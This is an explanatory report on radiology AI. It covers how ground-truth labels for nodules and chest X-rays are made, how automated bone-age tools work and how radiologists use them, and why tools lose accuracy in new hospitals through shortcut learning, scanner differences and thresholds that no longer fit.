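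Developers differ in how many radiologists must agree before a nodule counts. *DEHA-Net*, which outlines nodules, used only those in the public database that all four radiologists had marked. *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer* used the same database but accepted nodules on which at least two radiologists agreed. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* used a hospital's own scans and accepted nodules that either of two radiologists had marked.

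Requiring all four radiologists to agree removes doubtful spots, while accepting a single radiologist's mark keeps nodules that the others overlooked. But scores under the two rules aren't comparable. A tool that marked all 2,669 spots in the public database and nothing else would get a perfect score if one radiologist's mark were enough, but if all four had to agree, 1,741 of its marks would be false alarms, about 1.7 per scan.

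This also makes it harder to tell whether Dr. T was right to add two of the spots the AI circled to his findings. A follow-up scan might show whether they grew. Without one, his colleagues might disagree about whether he was right.

### Labels taken from reports

Panels of four are too expensive for the huge public collections of chest X-rays that researchers use to train and test networks. The creators mostly used software to extract labels from radiologists' existing reports.

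That software can misread a sentence. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) describe a patient with lymphoma and a fever whose doctor was checking for pneumonia. The radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled the X-ray as showing pneumonia. They also asked two radiologists to check the labels on 120 images from each of two well-known collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels, but the two also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the cases. Their verdicts are therefore good evidence that many labels are doubtful, but much less reliable for identifying which ones.

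Mistakes like the one about pneumonia are worse than random errors, because the program may repeat them whenever a report uses similar wording. The patient in the example had a catheter in the chest. If doctors often order X-rays to rule out pneumonia in such patients, a network trained on the labels might learn to associate catheters with pneumonia. The network would then score well against other labels from the same program, much like the copying tool in the table.

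Better software can fix the misreading. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's reading of 24,434 chest CT reports with the existing labels for 18 kinds of abnormality. The two agreed on 96.4% of about 440,000 labels, and radiologists settled the nearly 16,000 disagreements. Many researchers had treated the existing labels as correct. The method can't detect a nodule that the reporting radiologist missed or decided not to mention, because it only establishes what the report says.

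*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether the correct answers come from the report or the image. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the images.

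Across 12 kinds of abnormality, the image labels contained 794 positive findings, and the report labels were negative for 469 of them (59%). The report labels contained 618 positive findings, and the image labels were negative for 245 of them (40%).

Labels taken from radiologists' reports can differ from labels made by looking at the image alone without either set being simply wrong. A radiologist writing a report knows why the patient came, which can help her decide whether a white area is an infection or fluid. She may also leave out a small finding that is irrelevant to the doctor's question. Someone who labels only the image lacks this context and may only be able to say that part of the lung looks too white.

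Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two radiologists each see a finding in 10% of X-rays. They would agree by chance on 82% of the X-rays, mostly ones that neither marks. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17.

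The consultants did about as badly when they labelled images for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Their weighted kappa, which counts "uncertain" as a smaller disagreement than a flat contradiction, was 0.15, compared with 0.67 for fluid around the lung. When they labelled the reports, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four most common findings.

The report labels are more consistent, but they can still be wrong, because two people can agree perfectly on what a sentence means without knowing if it is true. For consolidation, where something other than air fills part of the lung, the consultants' kappa on the reports was 0.94, but the agreement between report labels and image labels was only about 0.22.

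The choice of labels also changed which AI models looked best. For fluid around the lung, the models ranked in almost the same order under image labels as under report labels. For atelectasis, Fytas and colleagues compared the rankings of a group of vision-language models that they had trained further on the hospital's X-rays, including some of the strongest in the study. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of about 0.21, where 1 means the same order), so a hospital looking for the best of these models would have been choosing more or less at random.

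### What better answers cost

A biopsy is usually the best evidence of whether a spot is cancer, but most patients never have one, and doctors can't justify biopsying healthy people to improve a dataset. Doctors biopsy only what somebody has found suspicious, so a cancer that everyone overlooked gets no biopsy. If the developers treat such patients as healthy, the label is wrong in the cases where a tool could help most. The 120-day window for Breast Mammo's biopsies would probably miss many of these cancers.

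Long follow-up catches more wrong negative results. Savannah, one of the Urbanside managers, thought a breast study needed at least a year to find them. Lehman and her co-authors followed women for that long through cancer registries. Follow-up is slow, though, and when patients move away or switch hospitals, the clinic can't tell whether they recovered.

Another problem with follow-up is that a cancer diagnosed months later may not have been visible on the original image. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, a UK study of chest X-rays, used the lung cancer team's later diagnosis as the reference for cancer and had a chest radiologist check whether the abnormality was visible on each of those patients' X-rays. The software got no credit for flagging the right patient if its mark was in the wrong place. To test whether the software found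 suspicious nodules, however, the researchers had to rely on the original radiology reports.

Where no such outcome exists, developers can ask more radiologists. If three radiologists are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. With five, it is right 99.1% of the time. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) used the majority vote of five radiologists who had looked at the images. This is a strong standard for chest X-rays, but it takes five times as much work as using one radiologist.

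Adjudication takes less of a third radiologist's time than a full reading. In *Validation of a commercially available CAD-system for lung nodule detection and characterization*, one radiologist marked nodules on CT scans without seeing the original reports. Another looked only at the places where the marks and the reports differed, and decided which was right. None of them saw the AI's results, which might have influenced their answers.

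With yes-or-no answers and the same 90% accuracy, two independent radiologists disagree on 18% of cases. If a third decides only those, the final labels are again 97.2% right, with about 2.2 readings per case instead of 3. The method's weakness is shared mistakes, because a nodule that the first two both miss never reaches the third. Real arbitrators may also favor one answer. In the Cambridge study, the senior radiologist mostly sided with whichever consultant had marked atelectasis or consolidation. Counting these findings as present if either consultant had marked them reproduced the senior radiologist's decisions very closely (kappa about 0.90).

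Another option is to test only on cases where the experts agree. *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019) had two more radiologists re-read 565 chest X-rays, partly to identify such cases. Using only these cases makes the correct answers more certain, but it probably also removes the difficult images and leaves the easy ones, which radiologists need the least help with.

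Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that it is a mistake to look for a single right answer, because people construct every ground truth through choices such as which cases to include, which categories to use and whom to ask. In one of their examples, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was right 74% of the time. After researchers merged the types into 5, a new model was right 92% of the time. Urbanside's managers made a similar choice when they relabelled enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal" for the triage pilot, which changed how many X-rays went to the front of the queue.

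Högberg and colleagues recommend that developers build several ground truths for the same problem, report the results on each, and describe what would have changed if they had chosen differently. They acknowledge that this costs more. The Cambridge results are a good reason to do it anyway, because a single set of labels would have hidden how unstable the rankings were.

Their more philosophical claim, that no ground truth is objective, is true in a sense, because somebody has to decide which women get a biopsy and how long to follow the others. But it is easy to take too far. A diagnosis from tissue under a microscope depends much less on opinion than a vote about a shadow on an X-ray does, and hospitals should care about that difference even if people construct both kinds of label.

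Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that hospitals ask the vendor where the labels came from, check the answer against technical reports and FDA documents, and compare it with the standard that experts in the field would accept. They consider a vendor's reluctance to discuss the labels a serious warning sign. Urbanside's managers decided to work with the hospital's own data scientists on a new breast tool with better labels.

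How good the labels need to be depends on what the vendor claims. If a triage tool is supposed to pick out the X-rays that a chest radiologist would want to read first, the opinions of a few chest radiologists are a reasonable standard. Opinions are not enough to support a claim that software finds cancer better than radiologists do. A panel's labels can show that a tool beats an individual radiologist, but not that it beats the panel, because the test marks the tool wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the panel.

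## How does automated bone-age assessment work, and when do radiologists accept it?

A child's bone age comes from comparing their X-ray with other children's, and no biopsy or follow-up can settle it. The best available answer is therefore the average of many careful readers' estimates, which is how Martin, Calder and colleagues (2022) define true bone age in *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*. By this definition, software can be more accurate than the radiologist who signs the report if its estimates are closer to that average than hers. Some radiologists now accept such software's figures almost every time, while others, like those at Urbanside, mostly keep their own.

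### Reading a hand with an atlas or a score

A child's finger bones grow near their ends. On a young child's X-ray, each bone appears as a shaft and a small separate cap, the epiphysis, with a dark gap of cartilage between them. As the child matures, the cap widens until it is as wide as the shaft, and eventually the two fuse. Girls go through these steps earlier than boys, so each sex has its own standards.

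The most widely used atlas, Greulich-Pyle, is based on middle-class American children X-rayed between 1931 and 1942. Often no picture in it matches the child's X-ray exactly. If the fingers resemble the picture for age 10 and the wrist resembles the one for age 9, the radiologist has to decide which matters more, and a colleague may decide differently. According to *Skeletal development of the hand and wrist*, radiologists can also make mistakes when they check whether the result is normal, meaning within two standard deviations of the average for the child's real age. Above age 7, one standard deviation is about a year, so a healthy 10-year-old can have a bone age anywhere from about 8 to 12.

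The Tanner-Whitehouse method replaces the overall impression with a score. The main scale of its current version, TW3, covers 13 bones: the two forearm bones where they meet the wrist, and 11 bones in the thumb, middle finger and little finger. The reader compares each bone with drawings and written descriptions and gives it a letter for its stage of development. Each letter is worth a number of points that depends on the bone and the child's sex, and a table converts the total into a bone age.

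Two readers who reach different totals can compare their letters to find the bone they disagree about, which they couldn't do with overall impressions. But making 13 judgments takes longer than making one, which may be why most doctors prefer the atlas. *Beyond chronological age* (Schön, Meißner and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 76% who prefer it among radiologists and endocrinologists, the doctors who treat hormone disorders.

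### One age for the hand, or one for each bone

Most newer tools are neural networks that estimate bone age in a single calculation. Stanford University researchers tested one of them in a trial described below. It takes a hand X-ray and the child's sex and returns one bone age, according to the trial's registry entry as copied by the website Syfrah (2018). Its developers trained it on X-rays to which radiologists had already assigned a bone age.

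BoneXpert, which the Danish company Visiana launched in 2009, uses older machine-learning methods to estimate an age for each bone. It traces the bone's outline, summarises its shape, brightness and texture in a small set of numbers, and converts these into an age. The overall result is the average for the 21 long bones of the hand and wrist, excluding any the software has rejected. The software estimates the age of the small, rounded wrist bones separately and leaves them out of the average.

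The software rejects a bone if it looks too different from those in the training data, because it is malformed, badly positioned or partly hidden. It also rejects a bone if its estimated age is too far from the average of the long bones. The allowed difference is 2.4 years for children over 7 and decreases linearly below that age to 1.2 years at birth.

Suppose 20 of a child's bones average 10 years and the middle bone of the little finger, which often fuses early in healthy children, comes out at 13. That bone is nearly 2.9 years above the average of all 21, which is about 10.1, so BoneXpert drops it and reports 10.0, a very small change. The check matters much more when many bones look wrong, and if fewer than eight remain, BoneXpert gives no bone age. It also rejects X-rays that are too blurred or too heavily sharpened, and X-rays of nearly mature hands if it can't use the radius, the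 forearm bone that keeps changing longest.

Martin and colleagues ran the software on 14,036 X-rays from two American children's hospitals. It rejected 59 (0.4%) because too few bones were usable and 84 for other reasons. Nearly all the remaining X-rays had at least 19 usable bones.

| | What the radiologist receives | What she can check on the X-ray | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one figure | One age | Whether the age suits the hand as a whole | Which bones influenced the age, and how |
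| BoneXpert | An outline and an age for each accepted bone, and their average | Whether the outlines fit, whether any bone's age looks wrong, which bones are missing | How the software turns a bone's appearance into an age |

A display like BoneXpert's would have shown Dr. D and her colleague at Urbanside whether their tool used the wrist bones, which they couldn't tell. But it wouldn't reveal an error shared by all the bones. If the software overestimated every bone's age by half a year, the outlines would still fit and the ages would still agree with one another.

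A neural network can also be built to follow the Tanner-Whitehouse steps, which could in principle give radiologists separate grades to check. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective Clinical Trial … of a New Tanner–Whitehouse-Based Bone Age Assessment Algorithm*, compared one such model with three paediatric radiologists on X-rays of 560 Korean children.

The refusals may be more valuable than the display. Martin and colleagues describe a study in which a network estimated bone ages from X-rays of shoulders and chests and gave no warning. A radiologist would notice that mistake, but might miss a misread hand if the error came from how the scanner had processed the image. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* reports that a network's estimates became inconsistent after researchers made simple changes to the images, similar to those that occur in ordinary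 practice.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the radiologist?

*Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that BoneXpert's root mean square error is 0.63 years against a single reader and 0.45 years against the average of six. Root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. The software is the same in both comparisons, but the second figure is smaller because averaging removes much of a single reader's error.

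If the tool's errors and the readers' errors are independent, their squares add up. Averaging six independent readers also divides the readers' share by six. With t for the tool's error and r for a single reader's:

0.63² = t² + r²

0.45² = t² + r² ÷ 6

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.194 = (5 ÷ 6) × r². A single reader's error, r, is therefore about 0.48 years, and the tool's is about 0.40. The reader's error accounts for nearly 60% of the squared disagreement between them. When a radiologist and the tool differ by eight months, her reading is more likely than the tool's to be the source of most of the gap, though she may take this as a sign that the tool is unreliable.

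The calculation also depends on the two sets of X-rays being comparable, and they aren't quite. The single readings come from Tübingen in Germany, and the sets of six come from the United States, where the readers disagreed more (a standard deviation of 0.68 years). With r = 0.68 in the second line, the tool's error comes out at about 0.35 years. Martin and colleagues get 0.33 because they use a slightly larger error for the average of six than 0.68 ÷ √6. On any of these estimates, the tool is more accurate than one reader.

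Averaging two independent estimates is also more accurate than using either alone. With errors of 0.48 and 0.40 years, the average of the radiologist's and the tool's estimates would have an error of about 0.31 years. This supports moving halfway towards the tool's estimate, which few radiologists seem to do routinely. Averaging works only if the radiologist forms her own estimate first, which takes the time the software was supposed to save. The real gain would probably also be smaller, because the software was trained on radiologists' estimates and reproduces some of their errors.

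Radiologists and bone-age software certainly share the atlas. In *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment* (Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Leipzig ran the software on hand X-rays of 1,653 injured children whose bones looked normal. It put adolescent girls about 11 months ahead of their real age and boys about 5 months ahead. Pape and colleagues think this is most likely because the atlas no longer fits today's children, who enter puberty earlier. If so, a radiologist who used the atlas perfectly would make the same mistake, and comparing her readings with the software's would not reveal it.

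Martin and colleagues also looked for gross errors. From 8,250 Tübingen X-rays, they picked out the 121 on which BoneXpert and the original reading differed by more than 1.8 years. Three of the researchers reread these without seeing either figure. BoneXpert was closer to their average in 85% of cases. It was more than 1.5 years off in 6 cases, compared with 72 for the original readings. One author works for Visiana. The software had also trained on these same X-rays, but it did so using the original readings, which would, if anything, have pushed it towards the original readers' mistakes.

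In a set of X-rays of healthy children from Los Angeles, the software's error was 0.75 years for African American girls and about 0.5 years for the other girls.

### What agreement with a radiologist can show

The Leipzig researchers also compared BoneXpert with four neural-network tools on X-rays of 306 children, using the average of three experts' readings as the correct answer. They found no significant difference in accuracy within the age range that covers about 90% of bone-age examinations. The average gaps between the tools were at most 0.036 years, or about two weeks. So choosing a tool that shows how it reached its estimate has little or no effect on accuracy. However, one of the tools, BoneView, rejected 62 of the 306 X-rays and doesn't accept children under 3, while two others gave an answer for every image.

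Many hospitals test a tool against their radiologists' existing reports, and the results are easy to misread. In Dresden, Schön and colleagues ran a commercial tool, Gleamer's BoneAge, on 1,516 hand X-rays that paediatric radiologists had reported without AI. The tool's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the radiologists', but the two were identical in only 45.1% of cases and within six months of each other in 60.2%. The correlation could be high despite these differences because the children ranged from 3 to 16, and hardly anyone mistakes a 4-year-old's hand for a 14-year-old's.

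The 60% is low partly because a single reader's error limits how high it could go. If that error is 0.48 years and follows a bell curve, even a perfect tool would come within six months of that reader in only about 70% of cases. Reader error doesn't fully explain the Dresden tool's result, though. The tool's root mean square difference from the reports works out at 0.79 years, compared with 0.63 for BoneXpert against single readers in Tübingen.

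The tool and the radiologists agreed to within six months in 73% of children with orthopaedic problems, such as a curved spine, but in only 54% of those with cancer. Schön and colleagues suggest that cancer and its treatment may alter the way bones mature, and that radiologists who know the diagnosis allow for this. Age could also explain part of the gap, because the orthopaedic patients were almost five years older on average and, in the whole group, the tool and the radiologists differed less in older children.

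*A comparison of two artificial intelligence-based methods for assessing bone age* (2025), a Turkish study of BoneXpert and a Korean network, found nearly perfect agreement between both tools and two radiologists. The researchers included only children whose bone age had already been found to fit their real age, so using each child's real age as the estimate would also have matched the radiologists' readings very closely.

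### The trial in six hospitals

Between July 2018 and August 2019, a group led by David Eng of Stanford University tested its network, which gives a single figure for bone age, in the daily work of 93 radiologists at six American centres. The trial randomly assigned each X-ray to be read with or without the tool's estimate, which the radiologist could accept or change. The radiologists knew the figure came from AI, according to the trial's public description, Stanford University's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*. Four experts who read the X-rays without the tool supplied the correct answers. Ridley (2021) reports the results in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*.

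| | Without AI (739 readings) | With AI (792 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| Errors over 12 months | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Errors over 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

The average improvement was about 18 days. David Rubin, a radiologist at New York University, wrote in an editorial that a gain of this size was unlikely to matter to patients, and that saving 40 seconds a few times a day might not justify buying the software. His argument about the average is reasonable, but the large errors deserve more weight. Mistakes of over two years fell from about 13 readings to about 4, and a mistake that big can make a healthy child appear to be outside the normal range.

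A radiologist cannot tell from a tool's single bone-age figure whether it is more accurate than her own estimate. Two X-rays from the group read without AI illustrate this. For a girl aged 6 years 4 months, the experts' bone age was 41 months, the tool's was 46 and the radiologist's was 69, so the tool could have prevented a serious error. For a boy aged 11 years 8 months, the experts' figure was 100.5 months, the radiologist's was 105 and the tool's was 126. Deferring to the tool would have added almost two years to the radiologist's estimate.

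At one of the six centres, radiologists were less accurate with the AI tool than without it. They changed accurate AI estimates to worse ones more often than radiologists at the other centres did. They were also better at reading bone age, so they had less to gain from the tool and better reason to trust their own judgment.

But rejecting correct estimates can't fully explain why these radiologists did worse with the tool, because a radiologist who ignored it entirely should have done as well as she did without it. They may also have followed some of its wrong estimates. Or the AI group may have happened to get harder X-rays, which is quite possible in a sample as small as one centre's share of the readings.

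Radiologists using the tool may, in general, have been less accurate than the tool alone. The Stanford network's mean error on 200 public test X-rays was 4.9 months, according to Martin and colleagues, while radiologists using it in the trial averaged 5.36 months. The comparison is loose because the X-rays and the experts were different.

The time a bone-age tool saves depends on the hospital's computer systems as well as on the radiologist. *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications for pediatric musculoskeletal radiology* reports that BoneXpert takes less than 15 seconds to analyze a hand X-ray. But when Guy's and St Thomas' in London assessed a commercial bone-age tool about three months after installing it, they found no significant time saving. This was probably because radiologists had to send each X-ray to the software by hand, according to *Current State of Community-Driven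 Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging*.

### Do less experienced radiologists defer too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Chang, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists' bone age assessment accuracy*, looked for it among six radiologists in Taiwan (two senior, two mid-level and two junior). In monthly sessions, each read 200 hand X-rays with and without a neural network's bone-age estimate, and marked whether they agreed with the estimate.

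With AI, the mean error fell from 0.74 to 0.46 years, and the share of readings more than a year off fell from 24.0% to 8.4%. Readings improved by at least a year in 16.8% of cases and worsened by that much in 2.3%. The senior radiologists rejected about a third of the tool's estimates, and the juniors about a ninth. Chang and colleagues conclude that less experienced radiologists are more prone to automation bias.

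The results don't establish that deferring to the tool was a bias, because it isn't a bias to defer to a tool that is nearly always better than you. The tool's mean error was 0.26 years, which no radiologist matched even with its help. The closest was a junior with a mean error of 0.30 years, who rejected only 18 of the 200 estimates. The researchers also never showed anyone a deliberately wrong estimate to see who would follow it.

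The tool may also have had an unfair advantage over the six radiologists. The correct answers were the average of two experts' readings, and the same two appear to have labelled the Taiwanese X-rays used in its training. If so, the tool had been trained to match those experts' readings.

An American trial could separate bias from justified trust. According to its registry entry on Syfrah, radiologists receive either a bone-age tool's real output or a randomised one, and the trial was expected to end in August 2026. Radiologists have no good reason to change an estimate because of a random figure, so any shift towards it would be a mistake.

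### Radiologists who hardly ever overrule the software

Thodberg and colleagues surveyed radiologists in European departments that already used BoneXpert. Of the 282 they wrote to, 97 replied (34%), and all but 1% of those said they would recommend it. The answers are probably biased in the product's favor, because two of the four authors work for Visiana, which makes BoneXpert, and the recipients came from its customer list.

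Among survey respondents, 40% never overruled the software's bone age, and another 43% did so in fewer than 5% of cases. At Urbanside, radiologists changed their tool's figure in more than 68% of cases. The gap is large, but the survey relied on self-reports, and its respondents worked in departments that had chosen to buy software designed to replace their reading. Some of those who never overruled the software may never have checked it, since 17% no longer looked at the X-ray.

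A radiologist who accepts the tool's figure without reflection is "unengaged", in the terms used for Urbanside. That would be alarming if the tool were marking possible cancers, but it may be sensible for bone age. If the tool's error is smaller than hers, replacing its figure with her own will make reports less accurate on average. Her reason for accepting the figure comes from tests of the software rather than from anything she sees in the individual case.

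The respondents seem to have reasoned similarly. Asked what mattered most for their trust in BoneXpert, 71% chose its performance data and publications, 48% regulatory approval, and 46% its refusal to read unsuitable images. Only about 31% chose the display of each bone's outline and age. The wording of the most popular option may have raised its share, since it included the phrases "good performance data" and "20 peer-reviewed publications". But the option about refusing images had no such favorable wording, and it was still chosen much more often than the per-bone display.

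In an earlier test at RWTH Aachen University, radiology residents also wanted little detail. Seven residents used BoneXpert for half an hour while researchers watched and recorded their comments. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Spare the details*, they called the display of its processing steps superfluous and found that it interrupted their work. Visiana then moved the processing into the background. However, the residents were objecting to an animation of the software tracing bones, not to a finished picture that a radiologist can consult when a result surprises her.

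Most of the surveyed radiologists still opened the X-ray. 60% did so to look for signs of disease, such as an inherited bone disorder or Turner syndrome, a chromosome condition that affects girls' growth. Only 14% did so to check the bone age. Departments with few bone-age examinations were more likely than busy ones to leave the rating entirely to the software (41% against 25%). Thodberg and colleagues suggest this is because larger specialist hospitals see more children with bone disease. They advise endocrinologists not to bypass the radiologist, even though their own product can produce a bone age without one.

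BoneXpert rejects some X-rays, but a doctor still needs to look at the ones it accepts. Martin and colleagues show four X-rays that the software accepted with only 9 or 10 usable bones. One shows a hand with a missing finger, and another shows abnormal finger bones that suggest an undiagnosed genetic disorder. The software could still calculate a bone age for both because enough normal bones remained. A doctor who read only that number would have missed both abnormalities.

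## Why does a tool's accuracy change in a new hospital, and how can the hospital test it?

Any published accuracy figure depends on the patients, scanners and settings used in the test. The bone-age tool in Dresden agreed with radiologists less often on children with cancer than on children with orthopaedic problems, so a cancer hospital would probably see more disagreement than an orthopaedic clinic. In external validation, researchers test a tool on data from hospitals that did not supply its training data, and they usually find that it does somewhat worse. Changing the tool's threshold can recover some of the lost accuracy, but some losses are a good reason not to use the tool.

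### Different patients

A smaller share of a tool's flags are correct where the disease is rarer, as in the earlier example of breast screening. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested one product in three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian one. Depending on the hospital, 4% to 33% of patients had fluid around the lung, and 14% to 89% of the tool's flags for it were correct. Several radiology societies suggest using AI where the disease is more common, according to Diagnostic Imaging's summary of their statement.

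The tool's sensitivity for fluid also ranged from 69% to 91%, which prevalence alone can't explain. Differences in severity may be part of the reason, because advanced disease is easier to see. Suppose a tool finds 95% of large tumours and 70% of small ones. Its overall sensitivity would be 90% in a hospital where 80% of the tumours are large, but 80% in one where only 40% are large.

A tool's accuracy also depends on patients' healthy tissue. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a test of the mammography tool Transpara on 200,000 examinations. Its AUC was 0.955 for women with the least dense breasts and 0.857 for those with the densest. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a fracture tool trained on younger patients. Its specificity fell sharply in older ones.

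A change in accuracy does not mean that the software is faulty. Radiologists also find large tumours more easily than small ones, so the fairest test compares the tool with the hospital's own radiologists on the same patients.

### Shortcuts learned from one hospital's images

A difference in prevalence between hospitals can also distort what a network learns during training. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

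The score of 0.931 overstated how well the network read X-rays. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. It did better on the mixture because where an X-ray came from was a strong clue to the diagnosis. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scored 0.861.

That figure follows almost directly from the numbers of patients. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH, so the rule ranks the two X-rays correctly in about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same institution, and the rule is right half the time by chance. Adding half of that 25% to the 73% gives an AUC of about 0.86.

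A network can easily pick up this clue. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from the two institutions. It relied heavily on the small metal marker that technologists place in the corner to show left and right. Cropping out the marker would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each image into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

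Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network used such clues by building training sets that differed only in how much the pneumonia rate varied between the two institutions.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more closely an image's source was linked to the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on images from the hospitals where it was trained. Its score at Indiana did not rise and may have fallen. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so chance could explain part of that drop, but not the gap between the two scores in the lower rows of the table.

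A tool can learn shortcuts even when it is trained within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients every time. Because 41.1% of the ward patients had pneumonia, against 32.8% of the emergency patients, a tool could have used the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers discovered only by looking through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the PACS stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed.

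Some shortcuts work in every hospital, so external validation can't expose them. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the tube that doctors insert to drain the trapped air. A network that learned to recognise these tubes would score well on any archive of treated patients, but it might miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who need help. Only a test on untreated patients would reveal this problem.

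The 2018 networks were research models, and commercial developers now train on images from many more sources. iCAD, for example, told Swiss researchers that it had trained its mammography tool on about 6 million images from more than 100 sites. That variety makes it harder for a network to improve its results by recognising one hospital, but the training images may still differ from those a particular buyer's machines produce.

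### Different scanners and settings

Two mammography machines can produce images that look equally good to a radiologist but have different brightness values for the same tissue, which can change an AI tool's score. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's tool, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine.

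| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at the machine's own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at the machine's own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

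Scores from the Philips machine remained about 10 points lower after the researchers adjusted for the women's age, breast density and medical history. According to an iCAD executive, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference.

With the shared threshold, the tool missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips mammograms. With a threshold set specifically for the Philips machine, it missed 8. The programme's radiologists had a sensitivity of 94.3% on the same machine without AI, so poor images are unlikely to explain the tool's misses. Blum and colleagues conclude that a clinic may have to stop using AI on some machines. Their figures probably overstate the tool's accuracy slightly, because they chose each threshold using the same mammograms on which they measured the results.

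Poor image quality can affect an AI tool's performance more than a radiologist's. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* describes an experiment in which Verboom and colleagues simulated blur, noise and contrast problems on 80 mammograms, then compared 13 breast radiologists with two commercial AI systems. Even if a radiologist can read a slightly poor image, the software may not read it accurately.

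### A threshold that no longer fits

A tool can rank patients well in a new hospital and still be unusable there. DeVries's *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a test of the product Mia on 55,916 screening examinations from north-east Scotland. Mia's AUC was an excellent 0.95, but at the vendor's preset threshold it would have called back 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had called back.

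The AUC did not reveal the problem because it measures only ranking. If every woman's score rises by 0.2, the order and the AUC stay the same, but many more healthy women score above a fixed threshold. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* reports a smaller shift between mammograms from two manufacturers' machines. The tool's AUC was 0.93 for one manufacturer and 0.92 for the other, but at the same threshold it caught 90.1% of the cancers on one and 81.8% on the other.

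In Scotland, the vendor calculated a new threshold from local examinations. The researchers then plotted the share of women the tool flagged each month and saw it jump from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The jump came on a different date for each mammography machine, and the dates matched an update to the machines' software. The AI had not changed, and the radiologists' recall rate barely moved.

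With one threshold for images made before the update and another for those made after it, the tool would have recalled 13.0% of women and caught 91.4% of the cancers found at screening. The first radiologist to read each examination recalled 5.4% and caught 86.1%. The new thresholds greatly reduced the tool's recalls, but it would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the radiologist and exceeded the UK's limit of 9%. The vendor recommends combining the tool with human readers.

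### How common is the drop, and how large?

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the published results of 86 algorithms on data from the source used to develop them and on data from elsewhere. Of these, 81% did at least slightly worse on the outside data. The performance measure fell by 0.05 or more for 49% of the algorithms, and by 0.10 or more for 24%. If a tool's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, it ranks the healthy patient above the sick one in a fifth of healthy-sick pairs instead of a tenth.

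However, about 46% of the algorithms showed little change in performance on outside data, and nearly 5% improved by at least 0.05, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. Yu and colleagues found nothing about the studies that predicted which algorithms would get worse. The outside datasets were much smaller than the original ones, so some of the rises and falls must be partly due to chance.

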